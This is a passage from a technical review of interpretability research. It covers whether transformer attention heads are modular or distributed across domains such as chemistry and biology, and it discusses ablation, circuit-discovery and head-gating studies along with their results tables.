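A head may also seem to change roles because chemistry and biology use different words. *Attention Mean Fields* offers a way to separate this from a real change in behavior. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella average a head's attention over a large corpus. This gives W_st, the average attention that token s pays to token t when t is present. For a particular text, the predicted attention is

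Â_st = W_st / (sum of W_st′ over all tokens t′ in the text)

and the predicted output is the sum of Â_st μ_t over the tokens in the text, where μ_t is the average vector that the head copies from token t. (For simplicity, each token appears only once in the text.) The head's deviation is its actual output minus this prediction.

Suppose a chemistry text contains "sodium" and ends in "reacts", and the head usually ignores every other word in it. If the head's average attention from "reacts" is 0.3 to "sodium" and 0.1 to "reacts" itself, rescaling these to sum to 1 gives predicted weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the real weights are close to the predicted ones, the head is attending to the words as it usually does. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, something about this text has changed its behavior.

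The deviation can arise because the head attends to unusual places, or because earlier layers have altered the tokens it attends to so that they carry unusual content. If a head's deviation is small in both chemistry and biology, the same word-level habits explain its behavior in both, even if its outputs look unrelated. If the deviation is large only in biology, the head is responding to something in biology texts other than which words they contain.

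When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by average deviation, heads already known to learn from the prompt were mostly near the top, along with heads that track position or content. Prompts that required more information from the context tended to produce larger deviations. Selecting heads by deviation gave task vectors that worked about as well as those found by patching, and needed only one run of the model.

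They also tested whether the corpus averages hold for other kinds of text, using corpora that included Wikipedia and books from before 1919. Averages from one corpus still predicted how the model's representation of each word changes from layer to layer in another. That is encouraging for comparing subjects, but the test covered only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about two-thirds of ordinary text. Words such as "ribosome" or "enthalpy" are almost certainly not among them.

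### The same computation in different heads

It is hard to tell whether a head in a language model does several jobs or part of a job shared with other heads, because nobody knows the true computation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences for which the best prediction is known exactly. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, and the model has to keep a separate running estimate of each factor.

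These estimates occupy orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream (groups of directions at right angles to each other), so changing one doesn't change the others. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) presents the theory that predicts this arrangement and methods for testing it.

The study found that even cleanly separated estimates need not each have their own heads. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to update one factor, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads available and the course of training.

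This freedom exists because only the total that the heads deliver to each subspace matters. Two models can deliver the same totals, as in this invented example. Factor A needs a weight of 0.8 on the first of two earlier positions and 0.2 on the second, and factor B needs the reverse. A negative strength means the head writes with the sign reversed.

| Head | Attention to positions 1 and 2 | Strength of writing to A | Strength of writing to B |
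|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, head 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model X, head 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Model Y, head 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 2 | −1 |
| Model Y, head 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | −1 | 2 |

In model Y, factor A receives a weight of 0.8 from position 1 (2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4) and 0.2 from position 2 (2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6), as in model X. Factor B's weights are also the same in both models. The two models perform the same computation, but removing head 1 damages only factor A in model X and both factors in model Y. Neither attention map in model Y matches the weights for either factor.

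The study calls its own version of these totals effective subspace attention. This measure combines attention patterns with what each head writes, and it recovers a clear, predictable computation even when the individual heads can't be interpreted. The artificial sequences show that a shared arrangement is possible, but they don't show how common it is in language models.

There is some evidence that a single computation can be spread across more than one head. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model trained on real text into many simple parts, chosen so that only a few are needed for any given input. The parts of the attention layers usually spanned several heads.

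The model has a typical previous-token head, L1H1, which gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one part of the layer's query matrix was responsible for this across the heads. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing any other query part made hardly any difference. The same query part, paired with a different key part, also made most heads attend to punctuation and line breaks.

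The heads seemed to read mostly different information from the tokens they attended to. If that holds, different heads could rank highest in two subjects even if the mechanism is the same. For example, a chemistry task might depend on information that L1H1 carries from the previous token, and a biology task might depend on information that a neighbouring head carries, while the same query part directs both heads.

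Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several heads but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Luger and colleagues are looking for a behavior that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. L1H1 can be recognised as a previous-token head on its own, so it probably doesn't meet that standard. The four-layer model also has only 67 million parameters, probably far fewer than Haiku 3.5.

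### Circuits that look specialised but are not

If several sets of heads can do the same job, a circuit search might find different sets for different inputs even when the computation is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying word frequency, which differs between subjects. For example, "enthalpy" is much rarer than "cell".

The main task was pure copying. The model saw five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five words again, and had to predict the target. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, or from a control that mixed the bands in proportion to how often each word occurs. All the words were lowercase and their lengths were matched across bands, so that frequency was the main difference.

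They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the connections between components and drops each one that barely affects the prediction. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised, as only 27% of the connections in a Pythia-1.4B circuit appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. Circuits for rarer words tended to be larger in the four bigger models, and they worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rarer ones. In Pythia-1.4B, rarer-word circuits had 92% accuracy on common words, while common-word circuits had 72% accuracy on rarer words.

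To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core that all five conditions shared, added the connections found only for one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the band's own words

The efficiency is near 1 if the extra connections help with any words, and near 0 if they help only with their own band. In Pythia-1.4B, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 0.97. The same number of random connections added one point. Across the five models, the efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation.

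The extra connections did nothing by themselves, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, complete circuits from repeated runs on one band shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, yet each worked as well on the data from the other runs as on its own data. Between 75% and 93% of the band-specific connections involved attention, so spurious differences are probably most likely to show up in lists of heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which compares circuits for different tasks, similarly finds that the parts the tasks share are mostly MLP blocks, and that attention heads appear mainly in the parts that differ.

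A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on each band's own words. It disappeared when the researchers set the removed connections to zero instead of replacing their signals with those from an altered prompt, so they attribute it to the replacement method. They also swapped the model's internal state between prompts from different bands. After these swaps, the four larger models gave the answer to the prompt that supplied the state at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better.

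To check whether the method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing components confirmed that the copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules overlapped little (a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule), and the transfer efficiency was −0.06.

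They repeated the core tests with prompts that required choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. Circuits again differed in structure, with efficiencies between 0.94 and 0.99 for words matched in length. Only Pythia-410M had a statistically reliable advantage on the band's own words, of about two points. But circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, so that part of the pattern seems specific to copying.

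Neither task required subject knowledge, and the tests examined connections between components, so they could have missed differences between token positions or between features inside a head. Word frequency did have an effect in the copying task, where the model's prediction settled in later layers for rare words than for common ones. If biology prompts use rarer terms than chemistry prompts, late layers may look more important in biology even if the circuit is the same.

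### Why connections matter as well as heads

Researchers often describe a circuit as a list of heads and MLP blocks, and test it by switching off everything not on the list. This test keeps every outgoing connection of each listed component, including those found not to matter. Suppose a search finds that a head's connection to one later head matters and its connections to twenty others don't. Testing by component keeps all 21 connections, whereas testing by connection keeps only the one that matters.

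Bayat Makou and colleagues tested only the core that all five conditions shared. Across the models, its accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% with only its own connections, and from 51% to 99% with every outgoing connection of the same components. In Pythia-1.4B, including every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 85 points.

A chemistry circuit tested by component on biology questions might pass because the test restores connections that the circuit lacks, which would hide any real difference between the two subjects' circuits. If two subjects use the same heads but connect them differently, their head lists would match perfectly.

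Even when the comparison includes the connections between heads, circuits with different structures may still do the same computation. Showing that the computation differs requires testing whether one domain's circuit, or the information in it, works on inputs from the other domain.

### Four tests of what a head carries

Philip Quirke separates four tests of a head's role in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*:

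- **Necessity:** removing the head damages one kind of prompt more than others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the type of computation from the head's output.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after removing the head, putting its original output back at certain positions repairs the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

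He tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral) on five kinds of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Each kind had 25 prompts.

Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. Removing the five heads chosen for this task lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time prompts and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of prompt. Classifiers using the outputs of the chosen heads could identify the kind of prompt well above chance. Restoring the output of the leading head, L0H0, over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%, so this head seems to contribute while the model processes the question.

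We can test whether L0H0's output represents the operation with two prompts. One asks for the time two hours before 5:00 (answer: 3:00), and the other asks for the time two hours after 5:00 (answer: 7:00). If L0H0's output on the second prompt means "add", moving it into the first should push the model towards 7:00.

In Quirke's prompts, the patch raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. A control patch, from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, raised it more, by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as likely. Answers in an impossible format also became more likely. L0H0's output therefore carried general information about the prompt it came from, not the instruction to add.

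Quirke also patched in the output from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation, such as two hours after 1:00, to check whether the patch only makes a familiar answer more likely. As another control, he put a prompt's own output back into it, which should change nothing. In later experiments he also used random changes of equal size as controls. He counted a transfer as successful only if the patch beat its controls and changed the top-ranked answer.

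Quirke lists eight results, for single heads and groups of five, in which restoring the output over the prompt repaired at least 70% of the damage, but none passed the transfer test. In Llama, for example, restoring L6H4's output repaired all the damage on comparison prompts, but moving that output into the opposite comparison had almost no effect. So a head could be necessary, readable and repairable in chemistry, and separately in biology, without anyone having shown that it does the same job in both.

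Quirke acknowledges limits to the negative results. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task went through the full transfer test, and the statistical analysis of those early results is incomplete. It is also unclear whether the method could have detected a transferable instruction. In Qwen, adding a vector known to encode a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Of three small models trained for the purpose, only one clearly formed an instruction that could be overridden.

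He also tried two-step arithmetic, such as (a + b) × c, and added a direction that separates addition from subtraction. Qwen never gave the other operation's answer, either in 32 attempts to switch addition to subtraction or in 32 attempts to do the reverse. The result was the same for a second form of problem. The matching experiment on Llama failed its validity checks before he added the direction, so it provides no evidence for or against transfer in that model.

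None of the tests patched large groups of heads. The translation experiment that moved a concept from one language pair to another needed about 80 heads together, so single heads and groups of five may have been too small to carry an instruction.

### What a different list of heads can prove

Even when the lists of heads for chemistry and biology differ by more than noise, the two circuits might be interchangeable.

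Transfer efficiency could be used to check this for subjects. Suppose the connections that the chemistry and biology circuits share give 40% accuracy in each subject. A researcher then adds the connections found only for chemistry. The following invented results would point to opposite conclusions:

| Result | Gain in chemistry | Gain in biology | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom difference | 40 points | 38 points | 0.95 |
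| Real difference | 40 points | 2 points | 0.05 |

The first result would mean that the "chemistry connections" help with biology almost as much, so the computation is probably the same even though the lists differ. The second would be good evidence of specialisation if the connections found only for biology raise accuracy in biology. If they don't, the biology prompts may be too hard for any circuit to improve.

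Even a real difference between the heads may reflect what the model knows rather than how it reasons. If the connections used only for chemistry run through a head that stores facts about elements, they would not help with questions about organs, even if the model looks up and compares facts the same way in both subjects. Prompts that supply all the necessary facts could test this, because a difference in stored knowledge should then disappear, while a difference in method should remain.

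Matching lists of heads also don't establish that the computation is the same. A polysemantic head could appear on both lists for unrelated reasons, and some heads, like L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B, favour opposite answers for different categories of question. Patching a shared head's output from a physics prompt into a target chemistry prompt would test whether the head does the same thing in both domains. The effect should also be stronger than that of patching in the head's output from another chemistry prompt that asks for the same thing as the target prompt.

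## Is the work of attention heads modular or distributed?

Cross-domain ablation means removing the heads that matter most in one domain and testing the model in another. In a modular model, each function has its own few heads, so removing the top chemistry heads should lower chemistry scores and leave biology scores almost unchanged. In a distributed model, functions are spread over many shared heads, so removing the same heads should lower both scores, or lower neither much if the remaining heads can compensate.

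A model can still have separate modules even if removing some heads harms its performance in every domain. Those heads may do a job that every task needs, while the rest of the processing for chemistry and biology is separate. Most published experiments compare tasks such as arithmetic, coding and grammar, which differ more than two sciences do, so their results probably overstate how separate chemistry and biology would look.

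### A few heads for arithmetic

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found the clearest evidence that heads are modular. When they set the outputs of five heads to zero in each of six open models, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 23 to 61 percentage points, while the average on four general tests fell by about one point.

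One way to find such heads is to test the model with each head removed in turn, keep the removal that lowers performance most, and repeat. Finding five heads this way in a model with 1,024 takes about 5,100 tests. Bair and colleagues reduced the number of tests with a method from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a signal from few measurements when most of its values are zero.

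If exactly one of eight heads matters, a researcher can find it with three tests. The first removes heads 5 to 8, the second removes heads 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the third removes heads 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the score falls only in the first test, head 5 is responsible, because heads 6, 7 and 8 were each also removed in a test where the score did not fall.

For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues ran 100 tests, each with a random 2% of the heads removed and each on 100 problems. They modeled the score in test i as

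y_i = b + Σ_j Φ_ij x_j

Here b is the estimated score of the intact model, Φ_ij is 1 if test i removed head j and 0 otherwise, and x_j is the change in score from removing head j. With 1,024 unknown values of x and only 100 tests, many solutions fit the data. They therefore used a method called Lasso, which picks the x that minimises

(1/2M) Σ_i (y_i − b − Σ_j Φ_ij x_j)² + λ Σ_j |x_j|

M is the number of tests, and λ sets the size of a penalty that pushes x_j to zero for any head that isn't needed to explain the scores. The five heads with the most negative x_j are the "maths heads".

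The model assumes that the effects of removing several heads add up, which fails when one head can compensate for the loss of another. The search is also noisy. Each test removes about 2% of the heads, so each head is removed in only about two of the 100 tests, and an unimportant head can appear important if it is removed alongside an important one. On average, the search recovered only a third of the top five heads found by removing heads one at a time.

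| Model | Maths accuracy, intact | Five heads removed | Share of accuracy lost | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 10.1% | 69% | −1.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 24.8% | 62% | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 37.8% | 52% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.9% | 50% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% | 22.1% | 73% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% | 22.5% | 51% | −0.2 points |

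Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their abilities more. The Llama results support this if we measure the loss in accuracy in percentage points, but the trend reverses if we measure it as a share of the original accuracy. The Qwen models show no trend either way.

In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the drop came from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13. Removing only these two lowered performance by about 35 points, compared with 6 points for five random heads. An earlier study of arithmetic found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. Removing the top five heads from the word problems lowered performance on bare arithmetic by 60 points, and removing the top five from bare arithmetic lowered performance on the word problems by 37 points. These heads therefore remain important despite a large change in wording.

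A task's heads are necessary but not sufficient for performing it. When Bair and colleagues kept those heads and removed most of the others, the model did poorly. How concentrated other abilities were also varied by model. Removing the top five coding heads lowered the score on a Python test by 49 points in Qwen-2.5-3B but by only 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Heads that every task needs

The search sometimes returned heads whose removal damaged performance on many tasks at once. Bair and colleagues call these "universal heads" and found them in the first two layers. Removing L1H29 from Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy on the school maths problems from 78.5% to about 1%, and on bare arithmetic and two coding tests to zero. The model repeated one sentence of its working over and over, or answered every question in a coding test with the same prime-checking function.

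Different tasks depend on these heads, but that doesn't show that the tasks share the rest of their processing. Bair and colleagues excluded these heads before measuring how specific the remaining ones were, which partly explains why they found little damage to other tasks.

"Universal" is also too strong a name for some of these heads. Removing L1H31 from the same model cut its arithmetic score from 85% to zero but changed its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by only 0.2 points. Removing any of the model's three universal heads hardly affected its ability to rhyme.

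### Heads for biology and chemistry questions

Bair and colleagues also applied their search to WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This comes close to comparing heads across sciences, although WMDP doesn't cover physics and its questions don't share a template.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered scores only slightly, from 72.5% to 72.0% in biology, 53.2% to 50.0% in chemistry and 45.9% to 43.3% in cybersecurity. This result is consistent with knowledge being distributed, or stored mostly in the MLP blocks. We can't tell from it whether the subjects use different heads, because the search didn't find heads that matter much for any of them.

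The lists of heads are no more helpful, because they change with the version of the search even within one subject. Bair and colleagues used four versions, and the top five for biology and chemistry never had a head in common. But this is weak evidence of specialisation, since the four biology lists also differ from one another. Only L31H14 appears on three of them, and no other head appears on more than two. L31H14 is also on three of the cybersecurity lists and two of the arithmetic lists, and it's one of the two Llama heads that Dotsinski and colleagues boosted to favour remembered facts. A last-layer head with so many uses is unlikely to be specific to biology.

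The smaller models behaved differently:

| Llama-3.2-3B | Intact | L0H14 removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.4% | 23.7% |
| WMDP biology | 64.5% | 23.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1% | 24.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7% | 25.6% |
| School maths | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| ARC Challenge (science exam questions) | 46.4% | 46.8% |

Guessing among four options scores 25%, so ablating a single head, L0H14, reduced the model to chance in every subject. A cross-domain ablation would show that biology and chemistry share their most important head, but the head probably has nothing to do with either science. Bair and colleagues suggest that it handles the multiple-choice format, like the heads that account for most of a model's MMLU score in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. However, the score on ARC Challenge, which is also multiple-choice, didn't fall. ARC is usually scored by comparing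 the probabilities of the full answers instead of the letters, so L0H14 may help the model choose a letter.

### Neurons that group by kind of reasoning

Han and colleagues make the strongest claim for modularity in their study of 46 tasks, but it concerns single neurons in the MLP blocks, not attention heads. On average, the important neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the 46 tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, which the researchers had taken from brain science. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

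The strength of the separation varied by domain:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Models reasoned well but made grammatical errors when their language neurons were removed, and they wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions when their physical reasoning neurons were removed. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so removing whole layers would have shown little separation between the domains.

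These domains are much broader than academic subjects. The physical reasoning tasks cover buoyancy, elasticity, solubility and temperature, so physics and chemistry questions fall in one group. Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and computer code. A model could therefore be modular in Han and colleagues' sense and still use the same parts for physics and chemistry.

Han and colleagues also suggest that training would produce modules because separation prevents interference. A model that works out a character's motives and a bullet's path in the same detective story has to keep the two computations apart, and training on one kind of reasoning shouldn't overwrite another. Brains save energy by using few neurons per task, but this reason doesn't apply to language models.

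This argument applies less well to heads. Unlike a neuron, a head can keep several jobs separate by writing their outputs in different directions, as the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does. Pressure to avoid interference could therefore produce separate directions within shared heads, in which case ablating a whole head would damage performance in every domain that uses it.

### Circuits that damage every task

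*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives the opposite result for larger units. It covers five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: adding numbers, evaluating logical expressions, completing "Mary and John" sentences, looking up an object's color, and answering two sets of science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. The circuit for the task consisted of the components that made the cut in at least half of the examples. They then set each circuit to zero and computed

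specificity gap = accuracy lost on task A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on task A without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. Across all models and tasks, the average gap was 0.7 points with one method of scoring components and 5.4 with another. For circuits built from single neurons in the same way, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

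The tiny gaps for heads and MLP blocks don't necessarily contradict the finding about the five maths heads, because the circuits also contain many MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% is 70 of 700 components. For addition, these include all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. A model with no MLP blocks would fail at almost everything, so it isn't surprising that removing this circuit hurt the other tasks too. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the typical circuit consists of MLP blocks. These results show that tasks share MLP blocks, but they provide little evidence about heads.

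The heads do look different in the parts of the circuits that tasks don't share. The researchers split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the parts that only one task used, keeping only components that appeared in every example's circuit. For five of the six tasks, removing the parts that only one task used hurt the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, where removing its own parts eliminated 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

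In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads. The researchers measured where these heads attend from the end of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task:

- **L4H10** gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no content. Many models have such heads, known as attention sinks.
- **L9H21** divides its attention between that marker and the prompt. In multiple-choice questions it attends unusually strongly to the answer labels.
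- **L15H18** gives 74% of its attention to the prompt. It attends to the digits in additions, the truth values in logic problems and the names in "Mary and John" sentences.

L15H18 is the best candidate here for a head that keeps its role when the subject changes. It seems to attend to whichever words matter for the question, so it might attend to element names in chemistry and organs in biology. But this evidence covers only the head's attention, because the study didn't test its output.

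The scoring method had a surprisingly large effect on the circuits found. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while one of the methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. A researcher who scored chemistry heads with one method and biology heads with the other would find a large difference unrelated to the subjects.

### Learned gates

The most direct evidence that heads work together in flexible groups comes from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025). *Causal Head Gating* multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, instead of removing heads one by one. It keeps the model's weights frozen and trains only the gates, so that the model predicts the right answers as well as possible.

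A trained gate near 1 is ambiguous. The head may be essential, or it may make no difference, in which case nothing pushes the gate down. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues train the gates three times. The first round has no extra pressure and gives a common starting point. A second round adds a small pressure towards 1, which gives a gate G⁺, and a third adds a small pressure towards 0, which gives G⁻. The pressure is too weak to move the gate of a head that strongly affects the answers. Each head then gets three scores:

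- facilitation = G⁻
- interference = 1 − G⁺
- irrelevance = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

A head that stays on despite the pressure to switch off is helping, and a head that stays off despite the pressure to switch on is doing harm. Here are invented values for three heads:

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harms | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
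| Makes no difference | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths, grammar and common-sense tasks. They ran each fit ten times with different random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation or interference in at least one fit, but few did so in every fit. Nam and colleagues take this as evidence against modular heads, because whether a head helps seems to depend on which other heads are active.

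The 84% measures variation between repeated fits on the same data, not between domains. It shows that a model has several groups of heads that can each do a task, and that each fit selects one of them. A head could be optional in this sense and still do the same thing whenever it is active.

Some variation would also appear by chance. If about 26% of heads facilitate grammar in a typical fit, and each fit picked them at random, 95% of heads would facilitate in at least one of ten fits. The real figure is much lower:

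| Task | Heads that facilitate in a typical fit | In at least one of ten fits | Expected if fits were unrelated | In all ten fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 26% | 70% | 95% | 1% |
| Common sense | 27% | 65% | 96% | 8% |
| Maths | 53% | 76% | over 99% | 27% |

The figures are averages over the four models. If the fits were unrelated, almost no head would facilitate in all ten, even in maths. Heads are therefore much more consistent than they would be by chance, but much less consistent than fixed modules would be. Maths uses the most heads, and its heads are the most consistent.

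Nam and colleagues also found a separation that looks modular. They trained a single set of gates on five simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or capitals, to keep the model accurate when the prompt gives instructions but make it fail when the prompt gives ten examples instead. On a sixth task, the model with these gates scored zero when given examples and, in most cases, well above zero when given instructions. Training the gates to do the reverse also worked. But the separation wasn't always clean. With gates trained to keep instructions working, accuracy at forming singulars and plurals from instructions fell from 98% to 21%.

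This design would suit academic subjects. A researcher could train gates to keep a model accurate on biology questions and make it fail on chemistry questions, using questions that require five functions, such as lookup and comparison, and then test the gates on a sixth function. Because the gates can select any combination of heads, failing to separate the subjects this way would be better evidence for shared heads than failing to separate them by removing one list of top heads.

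### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

Some studies find that tasks share most, but not all, of their heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares how GPT-2 Medium completes "Mary and John" sentences with how it answers questions about colored objects, such as what color the pencil is when the prompt also lists a black necklace and a yellow lighter. Both tasks require the model to choose one item from a list and copy it.

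The two circuits used 32 heads in total, and 25 (78%) were in both. In both tasks, early heads detect that a word has occurred before, and late heads copy an item into the answer. The middle step differs. For names, three inhibition heads make the copying heads ignore one of the names. For colors, three other heads direct them to the object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these three heads from reading the question, accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, roughly what the model would get by picking one of the three colors at random.

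The inhibition heads were active in the color task too, but they spread their signal over all the colors, so they didn't help. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more as it does in the name task, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as the name circuit predicts. This is much better evidence for a common mechanism than the overlap alone, because it shows that the same heads can do the same job in the color task when they get a clear signal.

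*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* objects that if the circuits for addition and for science questions also overlap heavily, the overlap figure need not mean that tasks share a method. This objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues, who counted only heads, not MLP blocks. They also point out that the circuit another group found for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small shares almost no heads with the name circuit.

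In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) compared three tasks in Gemma-9B: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, checking a sum, and checking the answer to a short word problem. They looked for the smallest set of heads such that any ten of them would restore part of the model's ability to tell correct inputs from incorrect ones. They measured this ability by training a simple classifier on the vector at the end of the prompt.

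The bar was low. For sums, the classifier scored 99% with the intact model and 55% with the most important layers removed, and the ten heads had to recover only a quarter of the difference:

0.55 + 0.25 × (0.99 − 0.55) = 0.66

Over 20 trials, the overlap between tasks depended on how often a head had to be selected to be included. With a loose cut-off, grammar and sums shared about 20% of their heads. With a stricter one, sums and word problems shared about 10%, slightly more than grammar and sums did. The tasks shared almost none of the heads selected in nearly every trial, which Chowdhary and colleagues call "super-heads".

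This could mean that each task has a few dedicated heads and many that it shares with other tasks. But very short lists of heads can have little overlap by chance. The heads also varied between trials, which Chowdhary and colleagues suggest may reflect several equivalent circuits for each task. And the classifier detects information that reaches the end of the prompt, which the model may not use to answer.

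### Do the groups match human categories?

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) asked whether a model's parts form groups and whether these groups match the categories psychologists use, such as memory, language and social cognition. They pruned three Llama models on many datasets to see which large blocks of weights were needed for each dataset. They then linked the blocks to the skills each dataset requires and used an algorithm to find groups of closely linked skills and blocks.

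The blocks formed groups, each with its own mix of skills, but the groups of skills didn't match the psychological categories at any level of pruning tested. Bhandari and colleagues also compared training only the blocks linked to a set of skills with training a random selection of the same number of blocks. Training the linked blocks changed their weights more but did not clearly improve accuracy over the random selection. Training every block worked best.

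This conflicts with Han and colleagues' finding that neurons matched categories from brain science well. However, the two studies examined units of very different sizes. Han and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, while Bhandari and colleagues used whole benchmark datasets, each of which may need several skills. The training experiment measures where a model can learn rather than where it currently computes, so a model could have separate heads for chemistry and still learn new chemistry anywhere.

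### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers remove. This table shows how much more a task loses when its own parts are missing than other tasks do, or than it loses without another task's parts:

| Study | Parts removed | Model size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bair and colleagues (maths) | Five heads | 1 to 14 billion | 22 to 60 points |
| Han and colleagues | 0.1% of neurons | 24 to 123 billion | 23 points |
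| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Heads and MLP blocks that recur in the top 10% | 2 to 4 billion | 1 to 5 points |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Neurons that recur in the top 10% | 2 to 4 billion | 27 to 29 points |

The last two rows come from the same models and tasks, so changing only the unit of analysis can change a result from distributed to modular. MLP blocks are the largest units, and nearly every task depends on them. Single neurons are small enough that a task can have its own, but looking only at neurons can miss the mechanism. Removing the neurons for the "Mary and John" task didn't reduce accuracy on it, probably because GPT-2's circuit for such sentences consists of attention heads and these models may solve them in a similar way.

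The work of attention heads is between modular and distributed, and heads aren't fully independent units. In all six models that Bair and colleagues tested, small groups of heads share their key and value matrices. Three of the top five arithmetic heads in Llama-3.2-1B are neighbours in layer 11 and belong to one such group, so the natural unit there may be the group.

Results also depend on how many parts are removed. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points as the share of neurons kept for each example rose from 10% to 30%. The highest-ranked parts tend to be the most specific, and a longer list adds parts that many tasks use. Removing one head from Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths accuracy by 28 points and removing five lowered it by 48, so the first head accounted for more than half of the drop. Removing five heads and removing 50 can therefore lead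 to different conclusions about the same model.

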